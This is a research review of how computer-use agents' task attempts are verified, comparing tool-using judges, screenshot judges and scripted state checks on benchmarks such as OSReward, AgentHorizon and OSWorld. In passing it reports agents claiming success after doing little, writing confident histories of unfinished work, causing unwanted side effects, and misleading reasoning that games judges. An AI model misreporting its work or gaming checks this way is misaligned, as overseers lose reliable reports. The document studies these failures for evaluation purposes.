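These results don't isolate the effect of letting the judge choose its evidence. When a model received the whole recording, each screenshot was only 512 by 332 pixels, and Qwen and Gemini received four frames merged into one image. A judge with tools could open the original screenshots, so some of GPT-5.5's gain may come from sharper pictures. Scores also depend on the software that supplies the tools, and Qwen scored 71.6% in one such harness and 51.2% in another.

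Even good judges often overlooked unwanted side effects. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 with tools correctly identified only 24.1% of them, compared with 77.7% of failures to achieve the main goal. A judge got no credit in this count if it rejected the attempt for a different reason. A verifier that looks only for the requested result can easily stop before it notices that the agent also published something.

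The failures in *AgentHorizon* are near misses by people. Agents also get stuck in loops, crash, or report success after doing very little, and the benchmark doesn't show how well judges with tools handle these failures.

### Judges with tools on office tasks

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a live machine with real agents' attempts. The benchmark's desktop part has 104 attempts at OSWorld tasks involving slides, documents and spreadsheets. They replayed the agent's actions from each attempt on a fresh machine to recreate the final state. The judge could then click around or look back at earlier steps. The cells below show error rates without tools, then with them.

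| Task type | GPT-5 mini, false positives | GPT-5 mini, false negatives | DeepSeek-V3.2, false positives | DeepSeek-V3.2, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides (42 attempts) | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Documents (24) | 39% → 28% | 56% → 28% | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets (38) | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

Tools reduced false negatives everywhere and false positives in most places. On slides, nearly all the benefit was in recognizing successes. The samples are small, especially for documents, so the individual percentages could easily shift by ten points or more.

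A judge with access to the machine still had to interpret what it found. Shi and colleagues attributed 60% to 67% of DeepSeek's remaining mistakes on office tasks to misreading what a tool returned. In about a fifth of the mistakes on spreadsheets and slides, the judge had failed to use a tool it needed. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5 mini did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its highest.

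### Knowing what to check and when to stop

A verifier that looks for its own evidence costs more to run than one that looks once. On OSReward recordings, VeriCUA used between 345,000 and 378,000 tokens per attempt, about ten times as many as three simpler judges together. Sun and colleagues recommend VeriCUA for filtering data and assigning rewards, where a user isn't waiting for the answer. *AgentHorizon* reports an average cost of $0.40 per recording for GPT-5.5 with tools.

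Verification can take less compute when the verifier has access to the machine, because reading a file returns a few lines of text instead of a series of images. On live phones, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per attempt. The generated script took 16,000 tokens and a minute. VAGEN needed an average of 11.9 screenshots per OSWorld attempt, while a judge that received the recent screenshots automatically used 14.1.

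Much of the work comes from poor choices about what to inspect. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who built a separate verifier also called VeriCUA, give the example of a task that requires notes on every slide. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. But one slide without notes is enough to prove failure, so a good verifier looks for such a slide and stops when it finds one.

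Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and a 4-billion-parameter model, both given instructions but no special training, agreed with the reference labels about 68% to 70% of the time, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks. After training on the outcomes of its own investigations, the small model reached 74.1% and used roughly half as many tokens for inspection as GPT-5.4. But on OSWorld alone, GPT-5.4 almost matched the trained model, with 81.9% agreement compared with 82.0%.

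The same study shows that VAGEN's method needs a capable model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, VAGEN agreed with the OSWorld labels 65.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a judge that only read screenshots. Together with Qwen's results in *AgentHorizon*, this suggests that tools can make a weaker judge worse.

### When the verifier abstains

VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of OSWorld attempts and 30% of ScienceBoard attempts. These abstentions do little harm when the verdicts only select training data, but a benchmark that counts them as failures understates the agent's success rate. By the official labels, the agent had succeeded in about 42 of the roughly 79 OSWorld attempts on which VeriCUA abstained.

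Long tasks make this worse because every hard requirement needs its own confirmation. If a verifier confirmed each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would confirm all ten requirements of a successful attempt only 60% of the time. Sun and colleagues did find that VeriCUA accepted a smaller share of successful attempts as the number of hard requirements grew.

Abstaining makes the remaining verdicts more trustworthy. On OSReward, the quick initial judgment rejected 625 recordings and was right about 83.8% of them. VeriCUA's investigation also rejected 179 of those recordings and was right about 92.7% of the 179. A developer collecting examples of failure would get more reliable ones this way, but fewer than a third as many.

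### Changing the state under inspection

A verifier that interacts with the machine can destroy the evidence it needs. In the budget task, if it tried to close the spreadsheet, Calc would ask whether to save the changes. That prompt is strong evidence that the agent hadn't saved them, but one wrong click in it would save or discard them. In a published example from *AJ-Bench*, the judge clicked twice on the picture whose position it was checking, and a slight drag could have moved the picture.

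VeriCUA restricts itself to a fixed list of read operations. It rejects arguments that could run other commands, and it compares the stored data it reads before and after each check to detect changes. On the phone benchmark, the harness also saves a snapshot of the final state, which takes about 15 seconds to restore. VAGEN's read-only mode is looser, relying on a prompt instruction and a second model that screens the verifier's actions. Cui and colleagues recommend running it in a sandbox with limited permissions.

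VAGEN also did nearly as well over repeated checks without the read-only rule, so harmful changes were probably rare on the tasks tested. This is less reassuring outside a test machine, where a verifier that logs in to the insurer's real website to look for a claim could withdraw or resubmit it, and restoring a snapshot would not undo that.

### When no live machine remains

If the machine the agent used is no longer available, replaying the agent's actions can recreate the machine's final state. *AJ-Bench* does this, but Shi and colleagues had to choose tasks that ended the same way each time. Wang and colleagues warn that a replay may differ from the original run, and that two machines with identical screens can differ in unsaved edits or other hidden state. They kept only attempts whose outcome was the same in six replays.

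Without a machine, the verifier can still investigate the recording. *SeekJudge* first turns each step into a few lines of text, including which element the computer-use agent clicked. One judging agent reads this timeline, picks a screenshot and asks a specific question about it. A second sees only that screenshot and answers. They repeat this up to eight times before the first gives its judgment.

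The design is based on an experiment in which the input always included the decisive screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same attempt made the verdicts worse, while adding the same amount of image noise didn't. The extra screenshots seem to do harm more because they look relevant than because they make the input longer. This supports choosing evidence even when the whole recording would fit into the model's input.

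But a verifier can't find evidence that the recording never captured. In the budget task, if no screenshot shows whether the file was saved, the Ctrl+S in the log suggests a save that the verifier can't confirm. VeriCUA's rules would leave the requirement unknown, and its final verdict would come from the quick judgment that it was built to improve on.

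## Whether screenshots hold the evidence and whether judges read it

A screenshot judge can reach a wrong verdict because the recording lacks the decisive evidence, or because the judge overlooks or misreads evidence that is there. The first problem calls for a fuller recording or access to the machine, and the second for a better judge. Much of the dispute between supporters of state checkers and supporters of screenshot judges is about which problem is more common.

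### What a screenshot can't show

At least six kinds of desktop state can decide whether a task succeeded without appearing in the judge's screenshots.

| Hidden state | Desktop example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaved edits | The agent retouches a photo in GIMP but never exports it | The image file on disk |
| File format and metadata | A report has the right name, but the agent saved it in the wrong format | The file's contents or properties |
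| Content scrolled away or covered | The agent should delete every blank row, and one remains at row 900 | Scrolling down, or reading the workbook |
| Background processes | A video export is still running when the agent stops | The list of running processes, or the finished file |
| Changes in another application | The last screenshots show a spreadsheet, while the email the agent should have sent is still in Drafts | Opening the mail program |
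| Brief effects | An "Export failed" notice appears and vanishes between two screenshots | A denser recording, or the program's log |

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes three attempts in which the agent's work was never saved. In Calc, the agent types the right formula but closes the window before saving the file. In GIMP, it never exports its edit, and in Chrome, its new bookmark does not persist. All three recordings look correct frame by frame, but a script that checks the final state rejects all three.

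Most of this state could be visible in a different recording of the same task. An agent that scrolled to row 900 or opened the Drafts folder before it stopped would leave better evidence, and even a file's format can appear in a properties window. The risk of missing work in a second application is especially common on long tasks. In *AgentHorizon*, 83.2% of the tasks use exactly two applications, so a final screenshot of one full-screen window may leave out the work done in the other.

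Brief effects, such as notices that soon disappear, are harder to recover afterwards. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge assesses phone recordings more accurately from screenshots of informative moments, such as text entry or a switch between apps, than from evenly spaced ones. With at most eight screenshots per attempt, accuracy was 89.3% for informative moments and 89.6% for even spacing. Brief notices may seldom decide a verdict, but neither method could recover a notice that no screenshot had captured.

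There is no good estimate of how often hidden state causes wrong verdicts on the desktop. In *CUARewardBench*, missing evidence explained one of 53 mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined 48 attempts at phone tasks that at least four of five judging methods got wrong when run with GPT-5 mini. In seven, the agent had succeeded, but the change wasn't evident in the screenshots. Labels made from recordings can miss hidden failures, and VeriCUA's gains from reading stored data suggest these counts are too low.

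### What EchoPath's verifier may not infer

A verifier's instructions can at least stop it from guessing when evidence is missing. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records a successful procedure in a desktop program and replays it on similar tasks. The software includes prompts for a model that checks individual steps and the final goal from screenshots.

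The prompt for the final goal forbids the model from inferring completion from Dock indicators, the menu bar, the status of background applications or assumed keyboard focus. For example, a mark under an icon in the macOS Dock may show that a program is running, but not that the window the user asked for is open. The requested result must be directly visible or proven by other evidence, such as a record of a completed download.

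For edits to text and formulas, the model must check not only for the requested words but also for extra or missing characters, old text that should have been deleted, and signs of unsaved changes. The prompt for individual steps allows for delays by offering four outcomes: succeeded, progressed, pending and blocked. For example, a Save dialog that has just opened counts as "progressed", not "succeeded".

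These rules would catch the unsaved budget spreadsheet if the model noticed LibreOffice's red icon. They wouldn't help if the agent had closed Calc and discarded the change, because the icon disappears with the window. Zhao and colleagues don't report how reliably models follow the prompts. EchoPath also stores a procedure for reuse only after an external check has approved the resulting file or other output, so it doesn't rely on screenshots alone.

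### OSReward's test of 27 judges

*OSReward*, which Sun and colleagues released in July 2026, mainly tests whether judges read the evidence they have. It contains 1,019 attempts on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, some as long as 100 steps. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models succeeded in 440 and failed in 579.

Three people independently labelled each attempt after looking through every screenshot, action and piece of written reasoning. All three agreed on 75% of the attempts. Two senior reviewers discussed the rest and discarded some attempts with quality problems. If an agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it on the computer, the attempt counted as a failure.

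Each judge received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the text of all the agent's actions and reasoning. The prompt warned that this history might wrongly claim success and that the listed actions might not have worked. Each table cell gives the result for all attempts, then for a hard subset.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% / 69.7% | 91.1% / 69.8% | 88.9% / 69.7% |
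| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% / 67.3% | 91.8% / 66.3% | 87.8% / 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% / 59.2% | 97.5% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% / 63.0% | 73.0% / 30.2% | 92.2% / 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% / 31.1% | 99.8% / 98.8% | 46.3% / 1.5% |

The hard subset has 284 attempts, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers rechecked them and corrected 18 labels. About 70% of the attempts are failures, many of which look like finished work. A judge that rejected every attempt would therefore be about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.7%. But Opus's balanced accuracy is also 69.7%, compared with 50% for a judge that rejects everything.

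Accuracy on this subset favours strict judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 trails Opus by more than 10 points in accuracy but by only 1.6 points in balanced accuracy, because it accepts many more of the real successes than Opus does.

Windows was the hardest platform to judge in this subset, and mobile was the easiest. The Windows tasks could run to 100 steps on 2K or 4K screens, so their length and small visual details may both have made judging harder. The whole benchmark has only 105 Windows attempts, which limits what the platform comparison can show.

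Judges had the most trouble catching perception failures, such as an agent misreading text or missing an error message, followed by action failures, such as a click in the wrong place. They caught poor planning more easily, probably because it shows in the agent's written reasoning.

### How judges accept unfinished work

Most of the 27 judges were lenient. Together, they wrongly accepted about three failures for every success they wrongly rejected, and even for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. The benchmark has only 1.3 failures for each success, so the surplus of failures can't explain the whole imbalance. Accepting an incomplete task was every judge's most common mistake and accounted for two thirds of all errors.

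Sun and colleagues also had a model sort the errors by type, and people checked the sorting. One type covers problems that left no trace in the last screenshots or the agent's closing message. Together, this type and wrong actions that looked plausible made up only about 8% of errors, by our calculation from the published shares. But some errors in the largest group, which involves incomplete tasks, may also be due to missing evidence, because the judge can't always see that a task is incomplete.

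In other cases, the evidence was clearly available but went unread. One task required the command `git status`, which never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account made the attempt look successful. In a Calc task, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data visible on the screen was nonzero.

Judges also overlooked unnecessary actions by agents that had succeeded. People found minor actions outside the task in 59 of 439 successful attempts. On the same attempts, the best judge, GPT-5.5, had a balanced accuracy of only 58.7%. The judges had the full list of actions, so here they missed evidence that was in the text.

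### Changing the screenshots and removing the text

Sun and colleagues then changed one part of the input at a time. The table shows the average change in accuracy and how many individual verdicts changed. The last row shows how much verdicts vary across repeated runs of the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
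| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No agent reasoning, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No agent reasoning or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, judged again | Little change | 6–9% |

They also varied the number of final screenshots from 1 to 16. Each judge's accuracy changed by two or three points, with no clear trend. Changing the screenshots therefore had about as much effect as rerunning the judge, and removing the text had a much larger effect.

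Sun and colleagues infer that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen. This would explain why judges accept false completion claims. When an agent treats an unfinished task as complete, it writes a confident history, and the judge takes that history as evidence.

### Other explanations for the same results

The text may also matter because it contains information missing from the last five screenshots, such as a filter the agent set early in the task. In the experiment, removing the text caused a loss several times larger on websites than on average, so the average loss on the other platforms must have been less than 7.2 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger loss on websites to typed text that the last screenshots can't show.

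Removing the text lowered accuracy, so the text helps judges more often than it misleads them. The published figures imply that removing all of it turned about 15% of verdicts from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Removing only the reasoning turned about 7% from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The reasoning therefore seems to mislead judges almost as often as it helps them, while the actions are more useful.

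The experiment also doesn't show that judges ignore the screen, because they always had at least one screenshot. *AgentHorizon* tested Qwen 3.6 27B without any. Given only the instruction and the action log, the model had a balanced accuracy of 57.7% and accepted 66% of the failures. With the whole recording, it scored 77.6% on the benchmark's hardest items and 96.0% on the easier ones. The test without screenshots used a different selection of items, but the gap is large enough to show that the images mattered.

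The same benchmark shows that judges can be lenient even without an agent's account to mislead them. Its human recordings contain no written reasoning or claims of success, yet GPT-5.4 mini, given the whole recording, accepted 53% of the hardest failures as successes. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary recordings, because other models had often misjudged these items.

Some models may accept work that looks finished when they are unsure. Qwen 3.6 27B labeled about 99% of recordings successful when it wasn't given the user's request. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between models on phone tasks. On the attempts that nearly all their judging methods got wrong, GPT-5 mini rejected 30 successes and accepted 18 failures, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected 7 successes and accepted 71 failures. Both models had the same recordings, so missing evidence alone can't explain why their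 errors differed so much.

The phone study also seems to contradict OSReward on what judges need. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of screenshots matters most and that the agent's reasoning adds little. With three screenshots and the list of actions, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's unchanged at 83.8%.

The two studies agree fairly well on the reasoning, which was worth 1.8 points in OSReward and at most 1.7 here. They differ mainly on extra screenshots, probably because OSReward's judges already had a detailed written history, so earlier screenshots added little. The phone judges usually had no written reasoning, and earlier screenshots could fill that gap.

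*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides better evidence that judges believe what agents write. It found that misleading reasoning from agents can make judges of web tasks accept many failed attempts. The agent's account therefore probably contributes to judges' leniency, along with their tendency to accept work that looks finished and their trouble reading details on the screen. Existing experiments don't show how much each contributes on the desktop.

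The effect of recording length is similarly hard to interpret. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's checks, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on recordings longer than 16 steps. They attribute the drop to the last five screenshots not being enough to confirm that a long task is complete. But longer tasks also have more requirements to check and more text to read. Testing additional screenshots on the long recordings alone would help separate these explanations, since an average over all recordings could hide a benefit.

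### More reasoning and more judges

Letting a judge reason for longer helped weak models more than strong ones. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at its highest setting.

Taking a majority vote of three top judges didn't help much either. It was about one point better than the best single judge and cost several times as much. Strong judges tend to misjudge the same attempts, so voting often doesn't correct their mistakes.

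On 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right. This is weak evidence of what any real method of combining the judges could achieve, because the pool includes judges as lenient as Qwen3-VL-30B and as strict as GPT-5.2. A pool of just two judges, one that always says "success" and one that always says "failure", would reach 100% by the same measure.

Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling judges to verify completion, as EchoPath's prompts do, but they didn't test this.

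### Training a judge to catch false successes

Training did more to reduce leniency. Sun and colleagues built two judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, from Qwen3.5 models. They collected about 320,000 verdicts from strong judges and kept only the attempts on which nearly all of them agreed, leaving 96,600 training examples.

This avoided the cost of human labels, but if strong judges make the same mistake on an attempt, their agreement puts the wrong label into the training data.

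After learning from these examples, the models trained with reinforcement learning on about 3,100 attempts. Most were false successes that they misjudged at first but sometimes judged correctly when they tried again. The table compares the trained judges with the models they started from and with Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap commercial model. Each cell again gives the result for all attempts, then for the hard subset.

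| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained as a judge | 98.9% / 97.7% | 59.9% / 14.1% | 79.4% / 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% / 66.3% | 86.0% / 57.6% | 86.3% / 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained as a judge | 92.4% / 83.7% | 74.5% / 36.9% | 83.5% / 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% / 68.6% | 86.2% / 60.1% | 85.6% / 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% / 86.0% | 79.8% / 44.4% | 88.2% / 65.2% |

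On the hard subset, OS-Shepherd-9B catches four times as many failures as the model it started from, but it also rejects many more real successes. Its balanced accuracy there rises by only six points, which means that much of the change comes from applying a stricter standard. Sun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly changed which errors the model made rather than how many. The model's image-processing component stayed fixed during this stage, so the change came from how the model weighed the evidence.

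Judging all 1,019 attempts with OS-Shepherd-9B costs about $1.36, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5 and $86 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues report that it beats every similarly priced judge on the hard subset, but this holds only for plain accuracy, which favours strict judges on that subset. Gemini 3 Flash costs about $2 and has higher balanced accuracy on both sets. OS-Shepherd-9B rejects more failures, so it may still be the better filter for training data.

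### An experiment to separate missing from unread evidence

OSReward can't show how much evidence is missing, because its annotators judged from the recordings and didn't inspect the machines. A better experiment would save a snapshot of the whole machine after each desktop attempt. Tested state checks and a person inspecting the snapshot would establish what happened. Reviewers who know the outcome would then search the recording for the decisive evidence and note whether it appeared in the screenshots the judge received, only elsewhere in the recording, or not at all.

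Each judge would assess the original input several times, then versions with one change.

| Change to the input | What a corrected verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| Add an earlier screenshot that shows the decisive fact | The recording had the evidence, but the judge didn't receive it |
| Add a new screenshot from the snapshot, such as the reopened file | The recording lacked the evidence |
| Enlarge the decisive part of a screenshot the judge already had | The judge had overlooked or misread the evidence |
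| Remove claims of success but keep the actions | The judge had relied on the agent's account |

The repeated runs matter because 6% to 9% of verdicts can change by chance. Adding an irrelevant screenshot would show whether a verdict changed because of the evidence or just because the input was different. The *SeekJudge* experiment always included the decisive screenshot, so it can't measure how often real recordings lack one.

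The experiment should also include pairs of attempts with identical screenshots and logs but different outcomes. In the budget task, the agent could press Ctrl+S in both attempts, with the save failing silently in only one. A judge that always gave the same verdict for the same input would be wrong about one attempt in each pair. If such pairs made up a tenth of a benchmark, that judge could score no more than 95%, even if it read every screenshot perfectly.

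## Whether the programmed checks are themselves right

Programs that check tasks by reading files and application state make mistakes too, and these distort the success rates that benchmarks publish for agents. They also distort the tests of other verifiers, because researchers often use a benchmark's own checks as the reference labels, as Sun and colleagues did in all of VeriCUA's tests on live machines. If a script wrongly rejects a completed task and a screenshot judge accepts it, the test counts the judge's correct verdict as a false positive.

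### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for such mistakes in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 57 were attempts at OSWorld tasks by three agents, and the other 93 came from four web benchmarks. They labelled each attempt as a genuine failure, a false negative, an attempt at a broken task that no agent could have completed, or unclear from the recording.

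GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled all 150 attempts. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The 104 were all 74 attempts on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. Where the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the rest. The other 46 attempts kept the label that both models had given.

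| Benchmark | Recorded failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. For OSWorld alone, the same method gives roughly 10% to 29%, so the audit can't show whether OSWorld's checks are better or worse than the others.

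OSWorld's battery-percentage task was one of the broken ones because the folder where Linux lists batteries and chargers was empty on the virtual machine. Dong and colleagues describe no other impossible OSWorld task, and both of the attempts they labelled as broken may have been at this one. In AssistantBench, the obstacles were search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to keep out bots.

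WorkArena's checks read records in ServiceNow, a business program, and none of their 24 rejections were wrong. With so small a sample, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 14%, but the result suggests that reading application state doesn't itself cause them. OSWorld's wrong rejections came from checks that didn't allow for other valid solutions.

The reviewers often disagreed. The two groups of people gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the 104 attempts, with a kappa of 0.59, and kappa between each group and each model was only 0.19 to 0.32. Agreement on ordinary attempts would probably be higher, since the 104 included every case that had divided the models. But the estimated error rate clearly depends on the reviewer. On those same attempts, one model considered 7.7% of the benchmarks' verdicts wrong, while one group of people considered 20.2% wrong. The confidence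 interval reflects only sample size, so the real uncertainty is larger.

When the two models judged the attempts again without screenshots, the number of false negatives they found fell from 14 to 8 for one and from 10 to 6 for the other. Much of the evidence that an agent had succeeded was therefore only in the screenshots.

But all the reviewers worked from recordings, so they could have missed an unsaved file and counted a script's correct rejection as a false negative.

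### A review of one agent's whole run

Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so they couldn't detect false positives. Cui and colleagues reviewed both accepted and rejected attempts when they corrected the labels for their tests of VAGEN. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted all 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, and the scripts had accepted about 202 attempts and rejected about 159.

Two researchers who work on such agents did the review and found no false positives among the accepted attempts. Among the rejected attempts, one reviewer found 37 successes and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. Only those 34 labels changed, because the script's verdict stood whenever the reviewers disagreed. About 21% of the recorded failures were therefore successes. That is higher than the 14% in the OSWorld part of the July audit, but both samples are small enough that the difference could be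 chance.

The share of recorded failures that were actually successes may also depend on the agent. Cui and colleagues' published results imply that it was only about a tenth for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. A weak agent fails often, so the script's mistaken rejections are a small part of its recorded failures. That part may grow as agents improve and real failures become rarer.

Cui and colleagues give three causes, each with an example:

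- The script expects one method. An agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of through the settings page, and the script rejected the result.
- The script lists too few acceptable answers. An agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script would have accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" or "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
- The instruction is vague. A user asked for a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script looked only in column C.

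The script is clearly wrong about the photo. Whether it is wrong about the table is more debatable, since many users would object to an empty column in the middle.

Finding no false positives in about 200 accepted attempts would normally mean the true rate is below 2%. But the reviewers checked the accepted attempts as a group, so they knew the script had approved each one and may have looked less carefully for faults. If they worked only from recordings, they could also have missed errors inside the files.

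Correcting the labels widened VAGEN's lead over a judge given only the final screenshot from 13 points to 19, because VAGEN had accepted nearly all of the 34 attempts that the scripts had wrongly rejected. Mistakes in reference labels can hide much of a good verifier's advantage. The result would be more convincing if someone other than VAGEN's developers had corrected the labels.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

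Both audits used OSWorld after its major repair. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the team had spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release in 2024. AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. Around ten people then spent about two months on repairs, and the team concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

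Some problems came from a website or the task set-up rather than the checks. Speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task needed. In another task, the set-up script pressed the down arrow eight times to place the cursor on the ninth line of a document, which failed if LibreOffice Writer hadn't finished loading.

Other problems came from answers nobody had anticipated. One task asked the agent to join two CSV files without saying what to do with the second file's header row. The repaired check accepts any reasonable treatment. Another asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the check now allows either spacing for the blank line between them. The team had also wrongly marked a task as impossible, though an extension could give VS Code the background the user wanted.

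XLANG Lab mostly changed the checks and left the instructions alone, to keep scores as comparable as possible. Many of the new checks are more tolerant. They ignore a missing dollar sign in a column of prices, accept a range of shades for a colour, and compare images by general appearance instead of exact pixels. This should reduce false negatives, but it could also introduce false positives, because an image check that ignores small differences might pass an image that lacks the small change the user asked for.

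### The errors that remained

Epoch AI examined a later version of the benchmark and concluded that about 10% of its tasks still had serious errors. One reviewer went through every task, another checked a random sample, and the percentage reflects how often they agreed. Epoch AI doesn't consider this error rate unusual for an AI benchmark.

In one task with a wrong answer key, the agent has to fill in missing values in a table and then calculate a typical price. Epoch AI's reviewers got 25.27, but the stored answer is 24.93. Another task involves rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month". Its check is too strict because it requires pickup and return at noon, although the user never mentions a time.

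Epoch AI also found a check that was too lax. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom, and the user asks to zoom out a little because the cells are too big. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10%.

Some instructions have no single right answer. One refers to films from the "IMDB Top 30 list", which the reviewers couldn't identify. Another is to align the first text box on three slides. One reviewer took this to mean the text inside the box, while the other thought it could equally mean the box itself. If two careful readers can't agree on what the user wants, a disagreement between a script and a judge doesn't show that either is wrong.

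This 10% is the share of tasks that are faulty, so it doesn't conflict with the two audits' higher rates of wrong rejections. A faulty check can still give the right verdict most of the time. For example, the faulty zoom check correctly passes an agent that reduces the zoom from 260% to 100%.

### Looking for false positives

A lax check gives a wrong verdict only when an agent produces the kind of wrong result it accepts, so reviewing past attempts may never reveal the fault. *Veritas* (2026) describes a way to search for such faults directly. A model reads the checking program's code, works out what separates a pass from a fail, and writes faulty results that might pass. A second model tries to refute each suspected fault. The method then runs the surviving examples through the real checker and counts a fault only if the checker accepts a result that is in fact defective.

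This method confirmed faults in 6 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 3 of 70 from TB-Science. These aren't desktop GUI tasks, but both benchmarks run tests on the final state, as many desktop checks do. The method should also work on OSWorld's scripts, with test cases such as a wrongly edited workbook. It would show which mistakes a script could accept, but not how often agents make them.

Research on checking mathematical answers suggests why false negatives have been easier to find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that mark text answers, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are almost always right (precision is at least 0.99). But they also reject some correct answers (average recall is 0.86 to 0.93), often because the formatting or notation is different. OSWorld's photo of Mount Hua is the same kind of problem.

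The review also concludes that whether a checker tends to accept failed attempts or reject successful ones depends largely on what it tests and who built it. Other desktop scripts may therefore be less strict than OSWorld's. The model-written scripts in the 2026 *ScaleCUA* paper, for example, accepted half of the failed attempts in OSWorld's applications.

### When judges and scripts disagree

The best judges in *OSReward* agreed with the existing checks on roughly 75% of desktop verdicts and close to 90% of phone verdicts. Agreement on web tasks was within about 6 points of the phone figure.

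Sun and colleagues note that the scripts are imperfect, so the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than these figures. But they attribute the low agreement on desktops to the judges' leniency. Across eight judges, 88% of the apparent errors on OSWorld were false positives, in which the judge accepted an attempt that the script had rejected. False positives were most common on long attempts and in applications where success is hard to verify.

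However, scripts that wrongly reject good work would produce the same pattern. Cui and colleagues changed 34 of 361 labels (about 9%), all from failure to success. If the scripts were wrong as often on the attempts in *OSReward*'s comparison, their errors could account for more than a third of the disagreements. This estimate is rough because the agents were different.

The judges' leniency is still real, because it also appeared when Sun and colleagues used human labels. But the 88% figure probably overstates it by counting some of the scripts' mistakes as the judges'.

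VeriCUA also examines cases where its verifier's verdict suggested that the reference label was wrong. A blinded model agreed with the verifier on 63% of them, with the clearest agreement on OSWorld. This check is useful for finding labels that people should review, but the blinded model may misread the same evidence that the verifier misread.

### Human labels can be wrong too

Having a person judge an attempt instead of a script doesn't guarantee a correct label. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 web attempts that the annotators of AgentRewardBench, a collection of human-labelled attempts, had marked as successes. The expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one showing a phone screenshot. With only 30 attempts, the true error rate for this kind of case could be from about 14% to 44%.

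People and scripts may also apply different standards. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* relabelled OSWorld attempts by hand and counted an attempt as a failure if the agent had caused unwanted changes that someone would have to undo. A script that checks only the requested result would accept the same attempt. Which verdict is wrong depends on whether such damage should count as failure.

### The case for repairing the checks

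Supporters of state checkers can reply that these errors are unusually easy to correct. Once someone fixes a script, such as the one that accepted only column C, the corrected version can rescore every saved final state. Wei and colleagues' checkers reached 94% agreement with human reviewers after this kind of repair. XLANG Lab published a log of its fixes and reran the main agents. A judge's mistake is harder to repair, because a new prompt that corrects one verdict may change many others.

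This is a strong argument for fixing scripts, but it depends on people finding the faults. User reports will tend to uncover checks that are too strict and miss ones that are too lax, because developers have good reason to complain when their agent fails unfairly but may never notice when it passes unfairly. XLANG Lab adds that most people who find a problem have little motivation to report it, and that some change the tasks on their own copies to get higher scores.

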